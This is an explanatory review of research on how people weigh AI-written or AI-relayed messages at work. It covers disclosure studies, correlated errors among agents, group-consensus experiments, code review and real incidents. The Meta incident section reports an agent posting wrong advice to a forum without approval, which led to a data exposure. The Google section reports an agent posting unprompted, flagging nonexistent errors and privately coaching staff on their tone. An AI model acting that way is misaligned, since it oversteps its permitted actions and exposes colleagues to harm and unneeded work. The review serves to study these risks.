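Some readers take signs of AI writing as evidence that nobody reviewed a message, which is slightly different from who wrote it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft employees, 76 people said this about stock phrases and formatting such as long dashes. This makes some sense, since a sender who edits carefully will probably remove them, but a sender can also delete the dashes without checking any facts. Another respondent complained about polished drafts in which "the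 confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

### AI rewriting can hide the person too

Someone who has worked with a colleague for years may notice when a message doesn't sound like that colleague, but AI rewriting could remove that clue. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured the effect with software that identifies authors. They trained the software on people's original writing, then tested it on other messages by the same people, before and after an AI rewrote the messages to be clearer and more professional.

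They used two attribution models. One, LUAR, converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its style, averages the lists for each author, and assigns a new message to the author whose average is closest. The other identifies authors by their characteristic short sequences of letters and words. The table shows how often each model picked the right author.

| Texts | Number of authors | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten | Letters and words, original | Letters and words, rewritten |
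|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% | 42.5% |
| Workplace email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 93.8% | 65.1% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 91.0% | 81.0% |

After rewriting, LUAR's accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points for blogs and 52.5 for email. It barely changed for news, because each journalist covered a particular subject and the rewriting didn't change the subject. Topic would often help identify the sender in an office too, since a message about payroll tax probably comes from someone in payroll, but it wouldn't show whether that person wrote the message or pasted it.

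Asking the AI to correct only grammar and spelling reduced LUAR's accuracy much less. When the AI was asked to improve the writing while keeping the author's voice, LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the author. The main rewriting model was very small, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash reduced LUAR's accuracy on blogs and email by similar amounts, between 52.5 and 60.5 points. Having more messages to compare didn't solve the problem either. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified the author every time from eight original posts, but only about half the time from eight rewritten ones.

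Malik and Awan didn't test whether people who know the author would be fooled. Colleagues also see the name on the message and know what that person is working on. The likely harm in a channel is that readers lose a warning sign. If a whole team polishes its messages with the same assistant, a post an agent makes through someone's account will look much like that person's usual posts.

Malik and Awan add that heavily rewritten messages may also evade AI-text detectors, so that neither the human author nor the AI's involvement is visible. They call this "double erasure". The worry is reasonable because earlier research found that paraphrasing can defeat detectors, but Malik and Awan didn't run a detector on their own rewritten messages.

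### Why senders don't mention the AI

Senders can have a selfish reason not to disclose that they used AI. Across 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) consistently found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people still expecting human effort in writing and thinking, which makes work done with AI seem less legitimate.

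Disclosing AI use reduced trust less among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it still reduced it. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Only exposure by somebody else reduced trust more than disclosure did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust in a sender by 15 points and exposure lowers it by 25. The sender can then expect to lose less trust by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. The sender can gain from silence while readers, who might have checked the answer more carefully if they had known, bear the risk.

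The penalty probably depends on the kind of message. Nakano and colleagues asked 261 people in Japan to rate the author of a text, told them that an AI had generated or edited some percentage of it, and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had written all the texts. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, caring and likability generally fell, and they fell most for social and personal writing. The texts included apologies, thank-you letters and a tutorial on operating new equipment, which is much closer to what people post in a technical channel. An engineer who admits that an AI explained an error code may therefore lose less trust than one who admits that an AI wrote an apology. Readers who knew more about AI tended to be more tolerant.

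Fear of the penalty is only part of why people don't disclose AI use, and it may not be the main reason. Of the 41 freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, five always disclosed it upfront and 16 did so only if a client asked. Most of those who kept quiet thought disclosure was unnecessary or even awkward because everyone uses AI, and weren't afraid of the client's reaction. One compared disclosure to discussing with your boss which software you use to send emails. Some also assumed the client had already noticed, and took the client's silence as permission.

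In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Banning AI might make this worse. Disclosure would confirm that freelancers had broken the rule, so they often saw a ban as a reason to say nothing. Freelancers can lose a client over a single job, so employees may behave differently. But employees seem just as likely to believe that readers can tell anyway, and a company could correct that belief without changing anyone's attitude to AI.

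### What colleagues think a sender owes them

Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work they receive. About 990 people answered in their own words.

| What the sender should do | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain and answer for it | 21.8% |
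| Avoid leaving the reader with extra work | 18.9% |
| Question the AI's answer instead of simply accepting it | 16.6% |
| Say that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| Say what they checked | 4.8% |

Five times as many people mentioned checking as mentioned disclosure. The question was open-ended, so people who didn't mention disclosure may still want it, but the ranking suggests that readers care more about whether anyone has checked a message than about who wrote it. Another 5.0% rejected special disclosure altogether or thought that the real lapse was failing to use AI.

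Fourteen people objected to general warnings such as "AI-generated, please verify", which one of them described as subcontracting the work to the reader. A sender could instead write, "I asked the agent. I ran the first two commands on the test server but haven't tried the third." Readers would then know to be careful with the third command, even if they couldn't tell whether the person or the agent wrote each sentence.

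Some of the expectations conflict. Fifty-nine people said AI-supported work should still sound like the sender, and some of them thought good use of AI leaves no visible trace. But a sender who leaves no trace also removes the signs that other colleagues use to decide what to check. These findings all come from one large technology company, and they cover what people say they want, not how they treat the messages they receive.

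### The cost of suspected AI work

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. In *Workslop* (2026), Liebscher, Lee and colleagues surveyed 962 full-time US desk workers. They found that 38% had received workslop and spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, and 52.7% had sent it to others. They also found that receiving it made people see their colleagues as less trustworthy and reliable.

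The slightly different figure of 40% comes from an earlier survey of 1,150 US desk workers, described in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*. BetterUp, a coaching company, ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab. The same six researchers wrote the original article on that survey and the 2026 paper, so the similar percentages aren't independent confirmation of each other.

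Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, report a survey at JetBrains, a company that makes software development tools. Of the 299 employees who answered the relevant question, 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads, the share was 73%. The time comes to about seven hours a month, twice the figure for workslop, but the JetBrains question was broader because it wasn't limited to poor work.

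People who spend hours checking and repairing a colleague's AI text are not over-relying on it. But the surveys can't measure how many AI-written messages people accepted without suspicion, and those messages are the most relevant to over-reliance. More people admitted sending workslop than reported receiving it. This could be because some of it went unnoticed, or because people judge their own work and their colleagues' by different standards.

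### Does not knowing the author lead to over-reliance?

Most of the evidence that people are more careful with answers they know an AI wrote consists of ratings, so it doesn't establish that they follow more wrong answers when they don't know. The financial advice experiment measured opinions and intentions, Schilke and Reimann's findings concern trust in the sender, and Nakano and colleagues measured impressions of the author. A medical experiment by Shekar and colleagues, quoted by Glessmer (2025), comes closer to a relayed AI answer. Participants rated AI-generated responses as highly as doctors' or higher, but they trusted responses more when the researchers attributed them to doctors. People don't always follow the advice they trust most, so this doesn't show whether the attribution would change what they did.

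Studies that measured what people did with advice give less support to the idea that an AI's advice has more influence when readers think a person wrote it. Logg and colleagues found that people favour an algorithm's numerical estimates over a stranger's, which suggests that an agent's estimate would lose influence if it appeared under a stranger's name. Neither Aydin and Malle nor Maier and colleagues found a significant difference in influence between an AI and a human advisor.

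Unlike the strangers in those experiments, coworkers have reputations. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advisors whose descriptions suggested high quality, so an AI's answer may gain influence when a respected engineer relays it and lose some when a new hire does.

Hidden authorship could also do harm by making people less likely to check what they read. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Either disclosure led them to check sources more often, but only the detailed one lowered their trust ratings. This was a small study of news readers, though, and looking up a source doesn't always lead people to the right answer.

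Shekar and colleagues showed participants AI responses of high and low accuracy, but recorded their ratings and intentions, not their actions. None of these studies counted how often people acted on right and wrong answers without knowing who wrote them. A proper test would attribute the same answers to an agent, to a colleague the participants know, or to no one, and count how many right and wrong answers people acted on. For now, there is slightly better evidence that hiding an AI's authorship reduces checking than that it makes people follow an answer more readily.

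Readers in a channel can also ask the sender how they know, which most of these participants couldn't do. One of Choudhuri and colleagues' respondents complained about coworkers who reply, in effect, that they don't know because the AI generated it. That answer is annoying but useful, because it shows that the sender can't vouch for the message. Asking works less well when an agent has posted through a colleague's account, because the agent may also write the reply.

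## Does agreement among several agents add weight?

Readers who doubt an answer, or don't know who wrote it, often look for a second opinion. In a channel with several agents, four more may arrive within a minute. If five agents all say a migration will take 80 hours, the estimate looks much more reliable than it would from one agent. Their agreement adds less weight the more often they make the same mistakes.

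### What agreement is worth

Take n advisors whose errors all have the same variance, v, and a correlation of r between any two of them. The error variance of their average is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the advisors were independent, r would be 0, and the average of m of them would have an error variance of v / m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent advisors that the group is worth:

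effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five agents whose errors correlate at r = 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisors (5 / 4.2). Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number can't rise above 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

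Suppose an engineer's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 20 hours, each agent's errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours, and the engineer's errors are independent of the agents'. The best weight on a single agent's estimate is 0.8. The best weight on the average of five agents' estimates is 0.95 if the agents' errors are independent of each other, but only 0.83 if those errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8.

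An engineer who wrongly treats the five agents as independent doesn't lose much accuracy. The final estimate's error is 8.8 hours, compared with 8.3 if the engineer gives their advice the best weight. But the engineer would expect an error of only 4.4 hours, and might promise a customer a date with half the slack it needs.

Agreement on a yes-or-no answer adds little weight when agents tend to make the same errors. Suppose each of five agents is right 90% of the time. On 80% of questions they all give the same shared answer, and on the rest they answer independently, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8. When all five agree, they are right about 91% of the time, compared with 90% for one agent alone. If they always answered independently, a unanimous answer would be right 99.998% of the time.

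The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, not between answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models' ratings were worth only about 1.6 independent evaluations, but it calculated this from the correlation between answers. Models that are all correct also give the same answers, so this method can undervalue a group of accurate models.

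### How often models make the same mistakes

Three studies directly measured the correlation between models' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two AI-written responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the two contradict each other. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known.

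| Study | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

The 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share avoidable mistakes, because even good forecasters all miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested are better evidence about current agents. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

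Using agents from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models and found that errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small models (0.07). Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, because their individual accuracy mattered more than the extra independence. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

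Unanimous agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. The nine models in Kohli's study were each right about 68% of the time, and on the 319 questions where they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. That figure would have been 99.99% if the models' errors had been independent. Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

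### Why agents err together

Agents built on the same model share the errors it learned in training. Giving them different names and instructions may change how they write without correcting those errors. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro researched how 1,499 forecasting questions had turned out, and disagreed on only 8.7% of them. Much of that agreement was presumably correct, but where all three made the same error, there was no disagreement to alert a reader.

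Models from different companies also have a lot in common. Spiro suggests this may be due to overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs, but didn't test these explanations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with shared characteristics, such as the same developer, made more of the same errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so shared errors may not disappear as agents improve.

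Many models can choose the same attractive wrong answer. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a reader who followed the majority would have rejected some of those correct answers.

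In a company, a plausible wrong answer may come from an outdated wiki page that every agent can search. If five agents rely on that page, their five replies are based on one piece of evidence, even if a different company built each agent.

The reader may have already seen the page the agents relied on. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) modelled a worker who combines their own evidence with an AI's recommendation. A worker who ignores the overlap between the two counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make the worker less accurate. Trusting the AI too little can partly offset this mistake.

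Agents in a thread can also read one another's replies. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which AI agents adopted the most popular opinion among them without being told to. It also describes two follow-up studies suggesting that agents can adopt wrong answers this way. The fifth agent's "I agree" may therefore add no weight to the first agent's answer. A company could have each agent answer before seeing the others' replies, but this wouldn't remove mistakes that come from a shared model or document.

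### Do people discount repeated evidence?

Readers could avoid being misled if they treated similar agents as nearly one source. Research on human sources suggests that people do this only partly. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed invented social media posts about genetically modified crops to 278 people. Participants first saw one post on each side, then three batches of three posts that all took the same side. Some participants saw a different expert quoted in every post, while others saw the same expert quoted each time.

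The first batch raised confidence by a similar amount in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. This suggests people can tell repetition from independent support, but they may need more than three or four messages to do so, and most threads are not likely to have more agent replies than that. The posts also named the expert, which made the repetition obvious, and readers would not have that clue if five agents posted under different names and profile pictures.

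*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment using group chat, which is closer to a workplace thread. In it, 127 people each discussed a factual claim and a question of values with three agents built on GPT-4o. For some participants, all three agents argued against their view throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two supported them. A third group started with that same split, but the two supporters switched sides one after the other.

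On the factual claims, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with the participant. When the agents adopted the opposing view one by one, participants' confidence rose later but ended higher than in the group with a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. In a thread, an agent that changes its answer after reading another agent's reply could have the same effect, although it may have found nothing new.

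When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held on to their own view more firmly. Some also dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. The experiment measured changes in opinion and confidence, but not whether people ended up closer to the truth. It also had no single-agent group, so it can't show how much the second and third agents added.

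### Panels of one, three and five AI advisors

The March 2026 experiment *More Isn't Always Better* compared panels of different sizes on questions with right answers. In its main part, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. For each prediction, they gave an answer, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisors in turn, and answered again.

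The advisors were simple statistical models called decision trees, all drawn from one larger model, and a language model put their reasons into words. Each advisor was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. A majority of three independent advisors with this accuracy would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%.

People gained much less than that. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and people did not do significantly better with five advisors than with one on any task. A second agent's reply may therefore be worth having, but these results give little support for adding a fourth or fifth.

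People's choices depended much more on whether the advisors agreed than on how many there were. The table covers the three-advisor panels, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All three agreed | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 40% |
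| Reoffending | All three agreed | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | All three agreed | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 35% |

People were much more likely to change their answer when the panel was unanimous, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the reoffending and dating tasks, switches to wrong answers rose more with unanimity than switches to right ones. Following a unanimous panel was still reasonable, because such panels tended to be accurate, and people's overall scores on those two tasks improved after they saw unanimous advice.

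The researchers didn't control when the advisors agreed. Unanimous panels presumably arose more often on clear-cut cases, so the cases themselves may explain some of the difference. Each participant also saw few cases in which the whole panel was wrong, so the percentages for those cases are imprecise.

In the five-advisor panels, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer when they disagreed with it. The switching rate fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. On the income task it fell from 88% to 74%, which could have been chance. But people didn't become better at judging the advice. On the reoffending task, when their first answer was wrong and the majority was right, they switched only 35% of the time, compared with 68% when the panel was unanimous, and they were no better at resisting wrong answers.

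A dissenting agent may be more useful at work than in the study. Participants had only a short profile to go on, so if they doubted the advice, they could do little except keep their first answer. An engineer who sees one agent disagree with four can ask it why, or test the command. But the engineer has to see the disagreement, and a bot that summarises the thread as "agents recommend restarting the service" would hide it. A three-to-two vote left people less confident on two of the three tasks and no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

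The experiment included another 88 people whose three advisors had human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, although one participant complained that "The third agent, William, felt a bit pushy." Giving agents friendly names may therefore matter less than whether they agree.

### When agents outnumber people

Each of these experiments paired one person with a few AI advisors. A busy channel may contain many people and agents, all influencing one another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using groups of 24 that played a description game for 40 rounds.

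In every round, the researchers paired each player with a random partner and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Players earned more money for higher scores. The researchers told players that a partner might be a human or an AI, but not whether any partners were AI, how many were, or which ones. Both the humans and the AI agents could adapt their wording as the game went on.

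Chen and colleagues ran five groups, each with a different proportion of agents. They measured agreement by how similar the players' descriptions were in the final round.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Groups with few agents and groups with many reached similar levels of agreement, but on different descriptions. With three agents, players settled on wording such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with 18 they settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards theirs.

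Because the agents all ran on one model, they had the advantage of starting with descriptions much more alike than people's. Their descriptions also changed less over the game. When agents made up a third of the group and the researchers told them to stick to their own wording, the group agreed less, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. With a weaker model that couldn't keep its wording consistent, the agents had less influence and the group agreed more.

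After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a human or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.463 points lower (95% interval 0.254 to 0.671) for partners they thought were AI, after controlling for the description's length and its similarity to their own and the group's descriptions. People were also more willing to adopt wording close to what the rest of the group was using. A description had to be about two standard deviations closer to the group's wording to offset the drop in willingness from seeming to come from an AI.

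This resistance faded when agents were the majority and reversed in the 75% group, where people were more willing to adopt wording from partners they took for AI. But they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people were conforming to wording that had become standard without endorsing it.

The evidence for the reversal is weak, because only six people took part in the 75% condition. Each proportion was also tested with only one group, so the effect of the agents is hard to separate from the quirks of that group. The −0.463 figure is more reliable, but its true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. It comes from 495 ratings by 55 people, and the analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent. Willingness was also self-reported afterwards, and people may have disliked a description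 first and then guessed that an AI wrote it.

The game is most informative about the language used in workplace threads. If several agents on one model call a fault a "cache inconsistency", the team may adopt the phrase and its assumption about the cause before anyone has investigated. Agents in a channel usually post under their own names, which might make people resist more, but the experiment didn't test agents that were identified as agents. If colleagues also fall silent once an agent has reacted, they will offer fewer alternatives to the agents' wording.

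The game can't show whether people would accept a wrong fact because most of the agents in a channel repeat it. Abstract shapes have no correct description, and players earned money by matching their partners, so it made sense to adopt the majority's wording. An engineer who needs to know whether a command deletes the backup gains nothing by matching the agents, and may be able to check by running it on a test server.

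## What has happened when agents answered questions in real workplaces?

In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed wrong advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum, and for almost two hours staff could see sensitive data they had no permission to view. Companies rarely publish what happens when people act on an agent's answer, so evidence from real workplaces is much patchier than evidence from experiments. Besides this incident, the most useful evidence comes from interviews at Google, where teams had an agent in their chats, and from counts of how often software developers act on AI comments about their code.

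### The Meta forum incident

The Information broke the story, using internal Meta communications and an incident report. An entry in a public database of AI incidents, OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), dates the reports to 18 March, and the incident happened the week before. The events went in this order:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
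2. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.
4. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. For almost two hours, employees could see company and user data that they had no authorization to access.

Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent should have shown its reply only to the engineer who requested it. That engineer was well placed to check the answer but had no chance to check it before everyone on the forum could read it. It isn't clear whether the engineer meant to post the answer eventually.

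Press accounts differ on who followed the advice. Techzine reported that the person who had asked the question did. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* mentions only "a second employee", who could be the same person or someone else reading the thread. If someone else followed it, the incident would illustrate a risk peculiar to shared channels, where a wrong answer can reach people who never asked for it. The person who asked could have made the same mistake in a private chat. Accounts also differ slightly on how long the exposure lasted, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at over two hours.

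Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent only posted an answer. Clayton also said that "no user data was mishandled". Several headlines called the agent "rogue", which is partly fair because it posted without permission, but a person then took the step that exposed the data. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent hadn't needed any special access, just a human who trusted its output.

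Clayton said the employee "was fully aware that they were communicating with an automated bot", citing a disclaimer in the footer of the agent's post and the employee's own reply in the thread. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks.

### What one case can show about labels

If Clayton is right, at least one person acted on an answer despite knowing that an AI wrote it. The employee's reply is better evidence of that knowledge than the footer, which the employee may not have read. But The Verge quotes neither the reply nor the disclaimer. Clayton also spoke first of "the employee interacting with the system" and then of "the engineer that acted", who are probably the same person but may not be. And Meta had a reason to stress how much the employee knew, since this shifts some of the blame from the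 company's tool to the person.

The case can't show that labels have no effect. Suppose a company's agent posts 200 wrong answers a year, and readers act on 2% of them without a label and 1% with one. The label would cut the number of incidents from four to two, but both remaining incidents would involve a labelled answer, so someone looking only at those two might conclude that labels are useless. Incident reports don't cover the times a reader sees the footer and ignores the advice. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with unlabelled answers, which experiments on labels provide.

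The kind of label is also unclear. If the footer only identified the author as a bot, it gave the employee no particular reason to doubt this answer. A reader who starts at the top of a post will also reach the instructions before the footer.

The incident doesn't show that agents give more dangerous advice than people do, either. The Verge notes that a human could have posted the same wrong answer, although a human might have tested it first. Comparing the two would require knowing how many wrong answers each posts on such forums and how often someone acts on them.

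### Google's team agent

Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied an AI agent in teams' shared channels in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026). The agent had its own account and took part in group chats, shared documents and bug trackers. People could tag it with a request, but it also posted unprompted. Over five months, more than 20 teams at Google used it, and it produced over 11,000 responses.

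The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams in June and July 2026, for about 45 minutes each. They chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the number of complaints doesn't indicate how common the problems were. The study did not measure weight of advice, and it relied on people's memories rather than observations of their behavior. The agent's developers co-authored the paper but took no part in the interviews or the analysis. The study is therefore most useful for learning how things can go wrong, including in ways that experimenters might not think to test.

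Participants' opinions of the agent varied widely. One called it a "lifesaver", while others ignored it or felt they had to watch everything it did. In one success, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, and it found one that a participant had posted a month earlier but that had got lost in the chat. The lead then approved the document.

### Old notes and uneven competence

The agent treated every file in a team's shared folder as equally current. It often cited old or speculative notes, and one participant described the agent as "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land". A longtime colleague would probably know that a plan from last spring was only a draft. The agent sounded just as sure about abandoned ideas as about current decisions, so readers couldn't use its tone to tell them apart.

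Opening the old note would seem to confirm the answer, but like an outdated wiki page, the note may no longer apply. Often only the people who wrote it can say whether it does.

The same weakness created extra work. The agent sometimes treated differences between two versions of a document as contradictions and left comments asking people to fix them. One participant described developers arriving in the morning to a pile of notifications about errors that didn't exist. An agent that raises many false alarms gives people a good reason to stop reading its messages, including the correct ones.

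People also found it hard to judge what the agent was good at. One participant said it did some things very well and others very badly, a mix you don't usually see in a person. It could be excellent at debugging and still misread ordinary social situations. Another said the agent had found a bug by a route no human would have tried, but had also cluttered documents after misdiagnosing a problem.

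It is often reasonable to generalize from a human colleague's skill in one area, because someone who solves difficult bugs has usually been around long enough to know the team's plans as well. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions about code but only 60% of those about current plans, and a team asks equal numbers of each. An employee working alone gets 75% of both kinds right. An employee who is impressed by the agent's debugging and follows it on everything gets 77.5% right overall. If a bad answer about plans leads the employee to ignore the agent entirely, the figure is 75%. Following the agent only on code would give 85%, but the employee has to know which kinds of questions it answers well.

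Some people gave up on the agent early, including one who began ignoring it soon after learning "not to trust it". Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar loss of confidence when people watched a statistical model make mistakes. But the interviews can't show whether this participant would have done better by continuing to listen. A person who ignores an agent may also never notice if it improves.

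Several participants compared the agent to a new employee, who would normally start with easy tasks and earn more responsibility by doing them well. One team kept the agent in the team's internal chat, where mistakes were easy to correct. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but Qadri and colleagues found that uneven competence often made it harder to build trust step by step. An agent that has summarized meetings well for three weeks may still be unreliable with a database command.

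People's patience with the agent also depended on how it was introduced. One participant, who felt it had been "thrust upon us," complained, "It's the person who speaks the most who is least invited." Another, whose team saw the agent as a shared experiment, wasn't very frustrated by its early failures. Two teams could therefore weigh the same agent's answers quite differently, even if it had made the same mistakes in both.

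### When colleagues stay silent

One participant described a "bystander effect", psychologists' term for people being less likely to help because others are present. When the agent reacted to a request in a group thread without helping, colleagues took the reaction as a sign that someone was dealing with it. The participant said that "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it".

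Emoji can cause the same confusion. Another participant said that colleagues use emoji to show they have seen or handled a message. When an agent adds one, people have to work out whether it means anything.

This matters for wrong answers as well as unanswered requests. A common argument for letting agents work in shared channels is that somebody will notice their mistakes. If ten colleagues read a wrong answer and each independently has a 20% chance of correcting it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If the agent's reply makes the thread look finished and each person's chance falls to 5%, the chance of a correction falls to 40%. These figures are invented, and only one participant reported the effect, but a small change in each person's behaviour could remove much of the protection that a large audience offers.

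Some participants said they had moved conversations to private chats without the agent, sometimes to discuss hiring and sometimes just to talk freely. Colleagues who leave a channel can't correct the answers posted there. The agent also sent people private messages coaching them on their tone, which several found disturbing. One participant suspected that the team had been using its chat less since the agent joined, but the researchers didn't measure this.

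### How often developers act on AI comments

Code review shows what people did with each piece of advice more clearly than chat does. When a developer proposes a change to a program, called a pull request, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the developer then edits the code or leaves it alone. AI agents now comment in the same threads as people on many projects, so researchers can compare how often developers act on agents' comments and on people's.

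The largest comparison, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), covered 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. It examined comments that proposed specific replacement code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined four earlier AI review tools on GitHub, along with human comments from the same projects and period.

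*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool that the software company Atlassian built and used in its own projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 comments by three AI agents on GitHub, but has no human comments for comparison.

| Study | What counted as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
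|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The final code was closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes fully dealt with at least one specific point | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The next edit changed the lines and resolved the issue | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8–72.9%, depending on the agent | Not measured |

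The rates for AI comments range from under 1% to over 70%, partly because the studies counted different things. Developers can mark a thread as resolved with one click without changing any code, and they can also act on a comment without marking its thread as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which developers had replied, and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

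Checking whether the lines changed isn't reliable either. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, simulated the histories of 441 review comments on small programs. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its lines had changed was wrong in 73% of the cases where the problem was still there. Because the histories were simulated, the figure isn't an estimate for real projects, but it is a reason to compare AI and human rates within a study rather than across studies.

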